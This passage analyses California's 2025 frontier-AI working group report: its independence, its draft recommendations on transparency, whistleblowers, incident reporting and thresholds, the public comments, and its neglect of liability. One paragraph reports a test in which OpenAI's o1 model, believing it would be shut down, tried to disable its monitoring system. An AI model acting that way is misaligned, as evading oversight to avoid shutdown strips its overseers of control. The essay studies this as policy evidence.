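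Wiener gave the first reply when he welcomed the group on the day of the veto. This is weaker evidence of the panel's independence than it may seem, because he wanted to pass another bill, needed Newsom's signature to do it, and had nothing to gain by insulting the people Newsom had just chosen. His reaction to the draft the following March is stronger evidence, because by then he had a text to judge. MultiState's *California's Blueprint for Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a newsletter that tracks state legislation, quotes him praising the draft's "brilliant research and thoughtful recommendations". He still had a political reason to be generous, since he planned to build SB 53 partly on the draft, but he would hardly have done so if it contradicted his own bill.

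A second reply is that Li was one of 23 authors, alongside lawyers, computer scientists and a former judge, and that two other people did the lead writing. Bengio, who had endorsed SB 1047, was among the 24 outside reviewers. This answers the charge that one opponent of the bill could have dictated the findings. It does less to answer the suspicion that people from three elite institutions might share assumptions, or that junior authors would hesitate to contradict the head of their institute. Ten of the 13 people in the writing and editing group came from Stanford, where Li was a senior figure.

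The draft is the best evidence of whether Newsom assembled the panel, or Li used it, to bury the ideas in SB 1047, and it did not argue against placing duties on developers. It recommended whistleblower protection, testing by outsiders and the reporting of serious incidents, all of which had been in the bill. MultiState, which noted that Li had lobbied against the bill, called the draft's closeness to the final version of SB 1047 "perhaps the most surprising aspect". The draft also warned that the opportunity to act would not last indefinitely. Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel’s Report* (2025) described some groups that had wanted strict rules as backing the work, while others wanted tougher requirements.

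This result counts heavily against the idea that the working group was a device for avoiding regulation altogether. It is much weaker evidence about a milder bias, which would show in what the report left out. The report recommended openness in general terms but avoided liability, as the critic in Tech Policy Press complained, and it declined to support any particular bill. A cautious academic with no company or investors might have done the same, because experts disagreed about the evidence and the group had a few months to work. The omissions could therefore reflect deference to industry or restraint, and it is hard to tell which because the report doesn't say who drafted each part.

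Cuéllar's move to Anthropic complicates the original objection, because someone who distrusts the panel could now make the opposite charge, that it served the company that wanted moderate rules. The group's emphasis on transparency was closer to what Amodei had asked of Newsom before the veto than to OpenAI's preference for federal rules. But no public evidence connects Cuéllar with Anthropic while the group was working, and Li, who had argued against Wiener's bill, put her name to the same text.

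## The March 2025 draft and its reception

The co-leads posted their draft on the working group's website on 18 March 2025. The draft was 41 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report co-authored by Fei-Fei Li stresses need for AI regulations* (2025). It began with a summary of eight principles, followed by an introduction to the technology and its risks and sections on historical cases, transparency, adverse event reporting and thresholds. The final report kept these five sections and added a sixth on the public comments.

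Bommasani and colleagues based their argument on published research, a scorecard of how much developers disclose, laws in other places and the history of older industries, and the group ran no experiments of its own. They also cited a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, in which 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited.

They defended this mixture by arguing that the science of testing AI was immature. Medicine often prioritizes randomized trials, they argued, but for AI "evidence" had to mean any systematic analysis that takes account of the emerging science and its wider context. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 for lack of empirical support, but this definition allowed his own experts to recommend preparing for harms that nobody had yet observed.

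### From expert review to historical cases

The draft based its account of the technology on the international review led by Bengio. It listed what models could do in early 2025, such as hold fluent conversations and help with small to medium-sized programming tasks, and what they could not yet do, such as carry out a research project lasting several days. It also adopted the review's division of risks by strength of evidence. Scams, abusive sexual images, bias, false answers and privacy violations had already done clear harm. The evidence on AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, large-scale job losses and loss of human control was growing but unclear. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, and others thought they might arrive within months.

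Bengio's panel called the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma" because governments may impose useless rules if they act early and may be too late if they wait. The working group advised officials to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. It also recommended rules that would make developers produce evidence as they went along. Amodei had given Newsom much the same advice before the veto.

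The draft then used three historical cases to show what can happen when governments wait. One was the internet, which engineers first designed for a small, trusted community. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a Cornell graduate student who wanted to count the connected machines, released a self-copying program that compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day. A court convicted him under a 1986 computer crime law, but the security flaws he had exposed remained when the network became commercial. The draft concluded that early choices become hard to reverse. Its figures for the cost are careless. It puts the damage to the United States at "millions of dollars annually" and in the next sentence puts consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

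The draft report used the history of tobacco to argue for openness. By the 1950s researchers had strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer, and the companies' own studies confirmed the harm, but manufacturers paid for research and publicity that made the question look unsettled. The first federal warning, in 1966, was a single mild sentence on the packet. Lawsuits eventually forced the companies to share what they knew, and their 1998 settlement with the states cost them an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

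The March 2025 draft used the energy industry to argue for outside checks on companies and for counting forecasts as evidence. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company stressed uncertainty in public. The draft argued that independent assessors could have given governments better grounds to act, and that a good model can justify a policy before the harm arrives. Its example was that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do extensive damage.

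The closest equivalent in AI to those climate models is a test in an artificial setting. Bommasani and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's o1 model was led to believe that it would be shut down for pursuing its goal, and tried to disable the system monitoring it in 5 percent of cases. They add that such results probably do not show an immediate danger.

The cases are better evidence for openness than for any particular forecast about AI. The early warnings proved right in each one, so the cases don't show how often such warnings prove wrong or what happens when governments regulate on a false alarm. The tobacco and oil companies also knew more than they admitted, whereas AI companies may be nearly as uncertain as everyone else about the gravest risks. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they did not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which publish safety frameworks.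 The comparison best supports the narrower point that a company usually learns about its own product's dangers first and may have a financial reason to keep quiet.

### The four areas of advice

The draft gave the most space to transparency. It named five subjects on which developers should tell the public more: where their training data comes from, how they manage safety risks, how they prevent theft of their models, how they test before release, and how people use the models afterwards. Much of its evidence came from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of 14 developers whose first author was Bommasani. On openness, developers averaged 47 percent for risks, 31 percent for measures against those risks and 15 percent for effects after release. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, noted in its comments that the average overall score had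 risen from 37 to 58 out of 100 between October 2023 and May 2024, but warned that some companies had since begun to disclose less. Because developers cannot find every fault in their own models, the draft also called for third-party evaluation, meaning testing by people with no contract with the developer. Companies' terms of service often forbid such research, so the draft favored a legal "safe harbor" to protect researchers from bans and lawsuits. More than 350 researchers and advocates had requested one in an open letter in 2024.

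The group recommended whistleblower protections because employees may know things that neither a company's publications nor outside tests would reveal. Most existing protections concern violations of the law, but an AI company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. The group therefore suggested that lawmakers consider protecting good-faith reports about a wider range of dangers. It also wanted a clear channel for such reports, partly to keep trade secrets and hazardous details from spreading. It deliberately left out enforcement and non-disclosure agreements, although such an agreement may be what keeps an employee silent.

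The draft report recommended a government system for reporting adverse events after an AI model's release, similar to the federal database where doctors and patients report suspected reactions to vaccines. Such a system was needed, it argued, because nobody can list in advance every way a general-purpose model might do harm. Lawmakers would have to decide which events count, what a report must contain, who has to file one and who may read it. The draft favored mandatory reports from developers, voluntary reports from users and, initially, a narrow definition of reportable harm. Agencies could often respond under powers they already had. Some of its writers had earlier helped write a similar recommendation for the federal National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. The draft acknowledged that people in other fields often fail to file even mandatory reports, and that reviewing reports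 is expensive. The federal system for cyber incidents may cost billions of dollars over ten years.

The draft report's main advice on thresholds was to choose a measure that fits the purpose of the rule. A law meant to spare start-ups might count employees or revenue, and a law meant to prevent misuse might look at how well a model performs on tests of dangerous skills. For frontier AI in general, the draft advised against using company size, because a small firm such as China's DeepSeek can build a very capable model. It also cautioned against relying on training compute, which SB 1047, President Biden's executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act had all used, because compute is a poor guide to how people will use a model. But a developer can estimate compute before training begins, whereas test results exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release.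 The draft therefore recommended using compute, if at all, as an easy first screen for models that deserve a closer look. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) likewise called compute "an excellent initial filter". The draft also recommended that officials be able to change the measure as well as the number when the technology changed.

### Was it a trajectory analysis?

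When the California Governor's Office announced the draft, it repeated Newsom's request for a trajectory analysis, but the announcement's opening paragraph described the draft only as a "science-based analysis" of capabilities and risks. The omission of "trajectory" matters because describing what models can do now is different from describing where they are heading.

The working group arguably delivered what it could. Bommasani and colleagues reported estimates that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about fourfold each year and the size of training datasets about two and a half times. They also wrote that, since the veto, developers had improved their models by using more computing power while a model was answering, as well as in training, and had begun to release agents, systems that carry out tasks of several steps such as ordering groceries. Experts were divided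 between expecting slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress, they reported, and each view had some evidence behind it. A single projection would have implied knowledge that the field did not have. In its December update, the group had promised only a review of recent research, which the draft provided.

The criticism is that the group borrowed all of this and added no projection of its own. The draft had no forecast, no dated scenarios, and no list of warning signs that would tell the state when to tighten its rules. The group praised modeling and simulation as forms of evidence but did neither, and most of the draft was about policy tools. In the same week, Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI systems to arrive "perhaps as early as the end of 2026". Readers may doubt a company's prediction about its own products, but events can prove it right or wrong.

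The draft fell short of the governor's own stated standard. It also weakened his reason for wanting the analysis, because his experts replied, in effect, that firm evidence might not come in time and that a well-designed law would help to collect it.

### No position on bills, and two missing state reports

The draft did not argue for or against any legislation. CalMatters reported that about half a dozen of the 30 AI bills then before the legislature concerned the ways AI raises prices, while others dealt with the environment, public health and energy rates. Another would have required businesses to disclose when they used AI in important decisions about people's lives. Because the group had confined itself to frontier models, the draft was of little use to the sponsors of most of these bills. It was much more useful to Senator Wiener, whose SB 53 was still a placeholder without its main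 provisions.

CalMatters also noted that the group had not mentioned two earlier state reports, one from late 2023 on the benefits and risks of generative AI and one from late 2024 on its impact on vulnerable communities. The omission probably made little difference to the advice on whistleblowers or thresholds. It is harder to excuse in the account of risks, where the draft relied on an international panel for harms such as bias and fraud and left out the state's own findings about its residents. It also suggests that the scholars worked somewhat separately from state agencies, which would not be surprising, since Newsom had put no state office in charge of the project.

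### First reactions

Wiener's response was among the warmest. MultiState quoted his statement that the research showed policymakers "must act with haste to impose reasonable guardrails". The draft was more cautious. It warned that the costs of inaction would be extremely high if those who "speculate about the most extreme risks" were right, but said it was uncertain whether they were. MultiState described the draft as "not quite a call to act immediately", which is closer to the text.

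Two other advocates of stricter safety rules welcomed the draft, with reservations. Koji Flynn-Do, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told CalMatters he was glad to see attention to safety protocols and testing, and thought the draft was right that the chance to regulate might soon pass. He expected some people to find it too strong and others too weak. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had endorsed SB 1047, called the draft progress but wanted "more specific proposals" about what companies should do and which regulations the state should pass. The draft cited the 2024 letter he had signed, which asked for whistleblower protection and adverse event reporting.

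Business groups liked the draft for other reasons. The Bay Area Council's *Newsom-Appointed Group Releases Draft Report on AI* welcomed the draft, defended the veto, and warned against "onerous and excessive regulations". The notice discussed none of the draft's specific recommendations, so it is better evidence of the council's trust in Newsom than of its support for the advice.

Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, praised the draft's survey of existing laws and agency powers, which would help keep new rules from duplicating old ones. Her association opposed a bill that would have required developers to disclose the copyrighted material they planned to train on, whereas the working group had asked for more openness about training data, partly because of copyright. CalMatters did not quote her on that part of the draft. SiliconANGLE reported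 that Dean Ball, a researcher at George Mason University who had criticized SB 1047, considered the draft a "promising step".

Anthropic agreed with the draft's emphasis on transparency, especially about how companies protect models from theft and test them for national security risks. It noted that the law did not require frontier companies to have a safety policy, even one of their own choosing, and said the government could change this in a "light-touch way". It also said that it already did much of what the draft recommended. A law based on the recommendations would therefore have required little change from Anthropic while making less careful competitors catch up. This made the position an easy one for the company to take, though it does not make its argument wrong.

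The sharpest criticism in that first coverage came from Jonathan Mehta Stein, chair of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which had cosponsored three bills in 2024 to protect voters from AI. He told CalMatters that the group mainly urged the state to wait and see, gave lawmakers little direction, and might stall bills against already documented harms. He argued that if California did nothing, other states would set the terms. By contrast, *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report*, from the Transparency Coalition (TCAI), another advocacy group, credited the draft with a persuasive case for acting now, before problems emerged.

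The Transparency Coalition read the draft more accurately on this point. The draft warned that the opportunity to act might close, and its three main cases all concern the consequences of delay. Stein was right, however, that it left lawmakers to work out most of the details. He also had reason to worry about bills on existing harms, since a governor could cite a report on frontier models as the state's answer on AI while the subjects it left out went unaddressed.

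### How close was it to SB 1047?

The bill's text bears out only part of the likeness that MultiState saw between the draft and SB 1047.

| Subject | SB 1047 (2024) | Draft report (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers must write and follow a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy | Developers should tell the public more about their practices |
| Outside testing | Developers must hire an independent auditor every year | The law should protect researchers who test models without a contract |
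| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against people who go to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner | Protection for whistleblowers, with its scope left to lawmakers |
| Incidents | Developers must tell the Attorney General within 72 hours | A government reporting system, compulsory for developers and voluntary for users |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute | A measure that fits the aim of the rule, with compute as a first screen at most |
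| Dangerous models | A means of full shutdown, and no release if an unreasonable risk remains | No counterpart |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute, and 30 percent for a later violation | No counterpart |

The draft matches SB 1047 most closely on whistleblowers and incidents. The match on outside testing is looser than MultiState suggested, because the group's definition of a third party excludes auditors hired by the developer. The Center for Democracy & Technology also pointed out that the draft left out third-party testing before release, which is when SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models. Bommasani and colleagues describe SB 1047's threshold as based on training cost, and do not mention that the bill also required a minimum amount of computing.

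The bill excludes harm from information available elsewhere, which is close to the working group's advice to concentrate on the risk that a model adds. MultiState did not mention this similarity.

SB 1047 and the draft differed most in what a developer would have to do about a dangerous model. SB 1047 would have barred its release. A law based only on the draft would have required the developer to disclose more about the risk and given outsiders and employees more freedom to speak about it, but the developer could still have released the model. The group had endorsed much of what SB 1047 would have done to make information public, but had taken no position on barring releases. MultiState suggested that the draft might mark the most regulation Newsom would accept, but was not sure he would sign even a bill that stayed within it.

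## The public comments and what they changed

The co-leads published the draft with an online comment form, open until 8 April 2025, 21 days after the release. In December the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2024) had written that feedback might also include structured workshops and in-person or remote sessions. Bommasani and colleagues mention only the form, an internal review and the expert review that preceded the draft. Gill passed the call for comments on to computing researchers on 31 March, eight days before the deadline.

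### The form and the responses

Respondents had to give only an email address. They could add their name, title, employer and sector (academia, government, civil society, industry or other), and all five questions were optional. The group asked what readers found valuable in the draft and how they might use it, what factors would affect California's path on AI governance, where scientists were struggling to agree, how people could use frontier AI to benefit Californians, and which published resources the group should know about. It invited remarks on particular sections only in the second question, and it never asked whether a given recommendation was right.

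Questions like these are better for collecting ideas than for testing a text. Most organizations with detailed objections ignored the questions and sent ordinary letters. The replies from the two that answered question by question show the drawback. For example, when the group asked about gaps in scientific consensus, the AI Alliance listed five open models that it promotes, at least three of them IBM projects.

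The group promised not to publish individual responses or attribute any comment to a person. It received more than 60 submissions but gave no exact total or full breakdown. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter and together supplied the "vast majority", so government agencies and everyone else sent at most a quarter.

Bommasani and colleagues sorted the comments into requests for clarity, criticisms of the content, and subjects outside the report's scope. They used words such as "several" and "many" instead of counts, and left out the praise to keep their summary short. They wrote that the group disagreed with many of the criticisms, without saying which ones.

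### The letters their authors published

At least eight submissions, from six organizations, are public. None of the six is itself a frontier developer.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) sent one of the most detailed comments. It supported the emphasis on transparency but warned that vague demands produce superficial disclosures and use up the limited political will to regulate. It therefore wanted developers to explain how they judge their own safeguards and how they decide that a model is safe enough to release. It argued that labeling a model's overall risk "low" or "medium" tells outside experts almost nothing, so developers should publish enough scientific detail for others to repeat their tests. CDT also asked the group to consider how to give outside evaluators access to models before release. It pointed out that companies now change their models through frequent small updates,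 which can add up to considerable changes even if no single update seems to merit a new safety report. Reports at regular intervals would cover these cumulative changes.

Staff at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organization, sent three letters, all titled *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) wrote about thresholds, Bullock and Arnold (2025) about whistleblowers, and Weil and Arnold (2025) about liability and insurance.

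Arnold and Bernardo worried mainly that a law's definition of the models it covers goes out of date. They predicted that lawmakers would leave out any means of updating it unless someone pushed for one, and said that SB 1047 had none except an adjustment for inflation. In fact, the bill also let the state revise the computing threshold starting in 2027. They suggested that a law could schedule reviews, name a competent agency to carry them out, and include a purpose clause that keeps the agency from stretching a law on extreme risks to cover everyday chatbots. They also wanted the working group to discuss exemptions and lighter duties for favored groups such as small firms, because arguments over a threshold are often about the burden on one kind of company.

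Bullock and Arnold called whistleblower protections "light-touch, innovation-friendly interventions". In their summary of the three letters, Arnold and colleagues wrote that the law should protect people who reveal dangers to public safety even when nobody has broken a law or company policy. California already protects reports of lawbreaking, so a new statute should focus on filling the gaps, including the lack of a clear reporting process or hotline.

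Two industry groups wanted the state to focus more on how people use AI than on the models themselves. The AI Alliance, a coalition for open-source AI, observed in its *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* that summarizing a restaurant menu and summarizing a patient's symptoms are the same technical task with very different risks. It did not want the state to make developers police everything their customers do. It also asked the working group to explain why California needed new AI rules when existing laws might be enough, and to present open-source development as an answer to public concerns about AI. The draft had discussed openness mainly as a matter of transparency.

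The App Association (2025), which represents small software firms, likewise asked for oversight scaled to how a model is used. It thought the draft put too much weight on training data, which does not show how well a model performs in a particular setting. The association seems to have reused text written for another purpose, since it calls the working group "the agency" and mentions "medical product sponsors", who have no role in the draft. Its point about testing models where people will use them is still reasonable.

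Two advocacy groups took the opposite position. The Transparency Coalition, in *California's AI Working Group Report is good* (2025), called for disclosure of where training data comes from and more research on incentives that had worked in other industries. It also asked why the working group would make companies report only adverse events when the state could check deployed systems at random before anything went wrong.

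The Greenlining Institute (2025), which works for communities of color, wanted developers to design models with the people most affected by them, and wanted consumers to be able to report harm to a state database. It gave the example of a Black woman who gets bad advice from a mental health chatbot. Her report alone would reveal little, but an agency that collected many such reports might find that the developer had trained the model on too little data about people like her.

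### What the group changed

The final report has 53 pages, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and the draft had 41. The account of the comments and a copy of the form make up about half of the added pages. Bommasani and colleagues list the other changes section by section. The table shows each one next to the closest request in the published letters.

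| Section | Main changes the group lists | Closest published request |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | New evidence of risk, relations between state and federal policy, national competitiveness | AI Alliance, on fragmented rules |
| Historical cases | Rewards and penalties as incentives, state and federal conflicts, models that companies use internally | Transparency Coalition, on incentives |
| Transparency | First Amendment limits, safety cases, openness, whistleblowers who are not employees | CDT, on the first two; AI Alliance, on openness |
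| Adverse event reporting | More emphasis on a narrow first definition, the danger of reporting fatigue | None; Greenlining Institute wanted wide reporting |
| Thresholds | Stronger criticism of relying on compute alone, more emphasis on updating | Arnold and Bernardo, on updating |

The new evidence on risk is the easiest change to confirm, because some of it did not exist in March. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added stronger safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model as a precaution. Some commenters had told the group that its account of the technology was out of date, but the group could have found this evidence without their help.

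The passage shows signs of haste. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "could not rule out that these safeguards were not needed", which has an extra negative that reverses the meaning. Their claim that the evidence had grown since the draft also rests partly on reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late February, three weeks before the draft. The April and May documents support the claim, but there are fewer of them than a quick reading suggests.

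The final report's First Amendment passage has the clearest link to a commenter. CDT listed the objections to mandatory transparency that the draft had discussed (privacy, security, trade secrets, innovation, and the risk of empty disclosure), which did not include free speech. A law that makes a company publish a statement can count as compelled speech, which courts generally judge by their strictest standard. CDT warned that recent rulings had called some of California's transparency laws into question. In a paragraph on this problem in the final report, the group advised that courts are more likely to uphold a requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the duty is not too burdensome.

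The group did not pursue the consequences of that advice. A list of the tests a developer ran is plainly factual, but a developer's opinion of how dangerous its model is may not be, and CDT and the group both wanted companies to disclose some of that reasoning. The group also added safety cases, structured arguments for why a model is safe enough, to its section on transparency, which comes close to CDT's request that developers explain their release decisions. However, the final report does not recommend reporting at regular intervals or include a plan for giving outside evaluators access before release.

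The group added a discussion of whether whistleblower protections should cover people who are not employees, such as contractors, as SB 1047 would have done. It left the choice to lawmakers, noting that wider coverage would make companies more accountable but might require them to set up more reporting channels. The suggestion probably came from someone other than LawAI, because the three takeaways LawAI published from its whistleblower letter do not include it.

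The change to adverse event reporting was smaller, since the draft had already favored a narrow first definition. The group now stressed that too many reports would hide the important ones, and that people tire of filing with several agencies. This went against the Greenlining Institute's argument. The institute's chatbot example depends on an agency collecting many reports that each look minor, which a narrow definition of harm would probably exclude at first. The group kept voluntary reporting by users, and recommended that agencies review the definition regularly and widen it if the reports showed new dangers. The final report does not take up the Transparency Coalition's idea of random checks.

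The coalition had more success on incentives. The group says it revised the historical cases to discuss rewards as well as penalties. The best example in the final text is pesticides, where California gives grants for sustainable pest control and fines people who break the rules. Other commenters complained that the cases showed policy successes but no failures, and the final report still has no case of a government regulating in response to a false alarm.

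Several changes have no clear source in the published letters. One concerns models that companies use internally, whether or not they later release them, a subject none of the eight letters raised. Bommasani and colleagues noted that biosecurity rules cover laboratory research even if no product reaches the public, and argued that AI needs oversight of internal testing too.

Many commenters wrote about subjects outside the group's chosen scope, including particular uses of AI, training for workers and students, public money for research, and whether the state has enough expertise to regulate the technology. The group summarized these comments, along with the wider debate over open models, as directions for further work. It strengthened its discussion of how openness relates to transparency, but it did not give the AI Alliance the endorsement the Alliance had asked for.

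### The compute threshold

Many commenters addressed the draft's advice to use training compute as a first screen at most. According to Bommasani and colleagues, some thought compute thresholds were useful and necessary and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly, but all acknowledged that the thresholds had serious flaws.

The published letters contain only the first of these positions. Arnold and Bernardo argued that compute is an imperfect measure with several practical strengths. Models that take the most compute to train tend to be the most capable, and developers are most likely to deploy them widely. A company can usually tell well in advance whether it will cross the threshold, and cannot easily disguise how much compute it used. They preferred compute to thresholds based on company size, and wanted lawmakers to pair it with tests of models' capabilities. Compute would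 be an easy way to pick out the models worth examining, and the tests would show which of them were dangerous.

They also admitted that compute thresholds have weaknesses. Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less compute. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, has a similar effect. A threshold based on training compute also doesn't count inference, the computing a model does while answering. Arnold and Bernardo concluded that a compute threshold needs regular updating.

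The group drew a somewhat different conclusion from the same developments. Its final report includes the principle that measures such as training compute "should not be used alone". Bommasani and colleagues still valued compute because developers can estimate it early and measure it fairly reliably, and because the operators of computing facilities may be able to check it. But they wrote that compute is a poor guide to how people use a model and has other weaknesses too. Text, image and video models need very different amounts, and a threshold goes out of date quickly. Developers are also shifting toward inference, and compute is hard to count when they use distillation or large quantities of synthetic (model-generated) data.

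The working group concluded in its final report that compute, if lawmakers use it at all, may work best as "an initial filter to cheaply screen" for developers who deserve a closer look. *California is trying to regulate its AI giants*, a press article on the report, called this "a harder line". The tone was harder than in March, but the practical advice was about the same. Commenters who wanted a firmer rejection of compute got more criticism of it in the text, but those who wanted to keep it could still cite the conclusion.

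The group adopted few of the other suggestions in the comment. Arnold and Bernardo had proposed also judging a threshold by how closely it follows risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is to companies, and how easily it adapts. The final report keeps the draft's three considerations: when a quantity becomes measurable, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Its section on thresholds doesn't discuss purpose clauses or exemption processes, but it does point to the European Union's AI Act, which lets the regulator consider measures other than compute and creates a scientific panel that can flag dangerous models below the compute threshold.

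Another addition is closer to the industry groups' concerns. In discussing thresholds based on a model's impact, the group added that the kind of use matters as well as the number of users, and mentioned hiring, housing, health care and criminal justice. The AI Alliance had made much the same argument with its examples of the menu and the patient, and so had Newsom in his veto message.

### Liability

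Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, was the most important subject that commenters raised but the group barely addressed. Three of the six organizations with public letters discussed it, and the Greenlining Institute wanted consumers to have a private right of action (a right to sue). The word "liability" does not appear in the group's summary of the feedback.

Weil and Arnold gave the fullest argument. They responded to the group's suggestion in the draft that encouraging insurance might lead the market to give more weight to public safety, arguing that this would not work without liability. A company has little reason to insure against harm to other people if courts will not make it pay for that harm. Forcing it to buy a policy would not help much, because an insurer that never expects to pay a claim has no reason to charge a reckless company more than a careful one.

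They also thought liability suited the uncertainty the group had described. Lawmakers who write detailed safety rules must know in advance which precautions work, whereas a court decides after the harm, when more facts are available. A company that expects to pay for accidents also has a reason to find the best precautions itself. They thought the case for liability was strongest for extreme risks and for harm to third parties, who never agreed to use the product and so could not bargain over its terms.

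Weil and Arnold argued that the group's own climate example supported their point. The draft cited the Stern Review, a British government study that put the cost of cutting greenhouse gas emissions at about 1 percent of global GDP a year. They noted that this estimate assumed governments would choose efficient policies such as a carbon price. Governments mostly did not, although the science was public, so openness about the danger had not been enough. Weil and Arnold expected the same with AI. Nobody can tax the risk of an AI accident, because nobody can measure it beforehand, but a court can often trace a harm to a particular system and make its developer pay.

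There are good objections to relying on lawsuits. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and Weil and Arnold acknowledged that some AI risks may be uninsurable. Commenters who favored liability disagreed about its limits. The Transparency Coalition wanted product liability with limits for developers who take proper care, and hoped it would help start-ups by encouraging smaller, safer models. Weil and Arnold warned against shielding companies from lawsuits merely because they had published reports and allowed outside testing. The App Association wanted whoever could best reduce a risk to be responsible for it.

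The group did not engage with most of this. Weil and Arnold quoted four passages from the draft, on insurance, courts, the energy industry and the Stern Review, and proposed new wording for two of them. All four are unchanged in the final report. The report treats lawsuits mainly as an expense that openness can help companies avoid. It says disclosure and outside verification could reduce a careful company's exposure to litigation and leave companies with poor safety practices the most vulnerable. The group added one clarification that Weil and Arnold may have prompted: its safe harbor for outside researchers should not be confused with proposals to protect developers. The group took no position on those proposals.

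*California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (Tech Policy Press, 2025) criticized the report for lacking "any substantive consideration of AI liability". That is largely fair. Bommasani and colleagues observed that courts fill the gap when laws are missing, and argued that secrecy leads to costly lawsuits, but they did not discuss who should pay when a model hurts somebody. A defender could answer that the group was studying ways to produce evidence, and that evidence helps courts as much as regulators, a point Weil and Arnold agreed with. That defense does not explain why the group left liability out of its account of what commenters had said, where a single sentence would have been enough. The legislature did not make liability central either. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) noted that SB 53 "doesn't focus on assigning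 liability" for harm.

### How far outsiders can check

Readers can rarely trace a change in the report to the person who asked for it, because only eight of the more than 60 submissions are public. Those eight came from organizations with policy writers on staff and websites to publish on. Academics supplied at least a quarter of the comments, but almost none of theirs are public, unless the lawyers at LawAI count as academics.

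Bommasani and colleagues also attributed the group's revisions to "further review, feedback, and the rapid pace of change" without separating the three. The First Amendment paragraph could have come from CDT, another commenter, or one of the group's own lawyers. CDT's letter cited a case in which the research group Epoch AI tested an OpenAI model on a mathematics benchmark and got results quite different from the company's. The final report cites Epoch's work on the same benchmark with a later OpenAI model as a reason for clearer testing standards. The list of changes does not show whether that passage was new or where the idea came from.

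Those limits apply most to the comments the group rejected. Anyone can compare the published letters with the final text and see that Weil and Arnold's amendments failed. But if a large developer privately asked the group to soften a recommendation, or a state employee warned that one would not work, the public could learn of it only from whoever sent the comment. The promise of confidentiality may have made such comments franker, but it also meant that only the group could judge whether its summary was fair. The missing discussion of liability gives some reason to doubt that it was.

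### The June release and the federal moratorium

Newsom's office released the final report on 17 June 2025, ten weeks after comments closed. Steve Wimmer, an adviser to the Transparency Coalition, considered it a positive step, although the group had not taken up his organization's main request, for product liability. The Tech Policy Press critic objected to the content and also to the timing, because more than half of the year's legislative session had already passed.

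The larger threat to the group's advice was a federal budget bill that the House of Representatives had passed on 22 May. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI. If the Senate had agreed, California could have done little with the recommendations that required companies to act. The commenters could not have discussed the House vote, because the comment form had closed six weeks earlier.

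The report does not mention the moratorium by name, but the revisions are relevant to it. The group added conflicts between state and federal law to several of its historical cases. In the tobacco case, it wrote that weaker federal regulation had overridden the states' attempts to respond to the harm. In the introduction, the group argued that states can protect their residents while leaving room for federal action that offers "a comparable degree of protection". The moratorium would not have met that condition, because it would have overridden state laws without putting any federal protection in their place. The group also conceded part of the case for a single national policy when it called for states to align their rules.

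On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, so California's legislators could keep working from the report.

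## Who was consulted and who was not

Twenty-four experts read the draft before the public did, and the co-leads thank them by name in the final report. That list is the best evidence of whose advice the co-leads sought, because anyone could submit the comment form.

### The 24 named reviewers

Bommasani and colleagues call this step an "initial round of external expert review". None of the reviewers was an author, but most worked at the same institution as an author.

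| Affiliation in the final report | Reviewers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| UC Berkeley | Susan Graham, David Evan Harris, Deirdre Mulligan, Janet Napolitano, Jessica Newman, Brandie Nonnecke, DJ Patil, Andrew Reddie, Pamela Samuelson, Ion Stoica | 10 |
| Harvard Law School | Molly Cinnamon, Joshua Joseph, Lawrence Lessig, Jordi Weinstock | 4 |
| Stanford Law School | David Engstrom | 1 |
| Other universities | Mark Geistfeld (New York University), Gillian Hadfield (Johns Hopkins), Arvind Narayanan (Princeton), Peter Salib (Houston), Helen Toner (Georgetown) | 5 |
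| Research institutes | Markus Anderljung (Centre for the Governance of AI), Yoshua Bengio (Mila) | 2 |
| None given | Miles Brundage, Jason Elliott | 2 |

Graham, Patil, Samuelson and Stoica all had posts in the Berkeley college that Chayes heads. Three other Berkeley reviewers belonged to the CITRIS Policy Lab. CITRIS's *Policy Lab affiliates review state’s AI working report* names Nonnecke as the lab's director and Harris and Newman as affiliates. The four Harvard reviewers worked at the law school where Jonathan Zittrain, one of the report's senior advisers, teaches. Fifteen of the 24 reviewers came from an institution that also supplied an author. Thirty of the 47 authors and reviewers were at Stanford or Berkeley.

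The co-leads could easily have asked more reviewers they did not know, and scientific journals usually avoid sending a manuscript to an author's close colleagues. Colleagues can be harsh critics, though, and nothing suggests that these reviewers went easy on the text.

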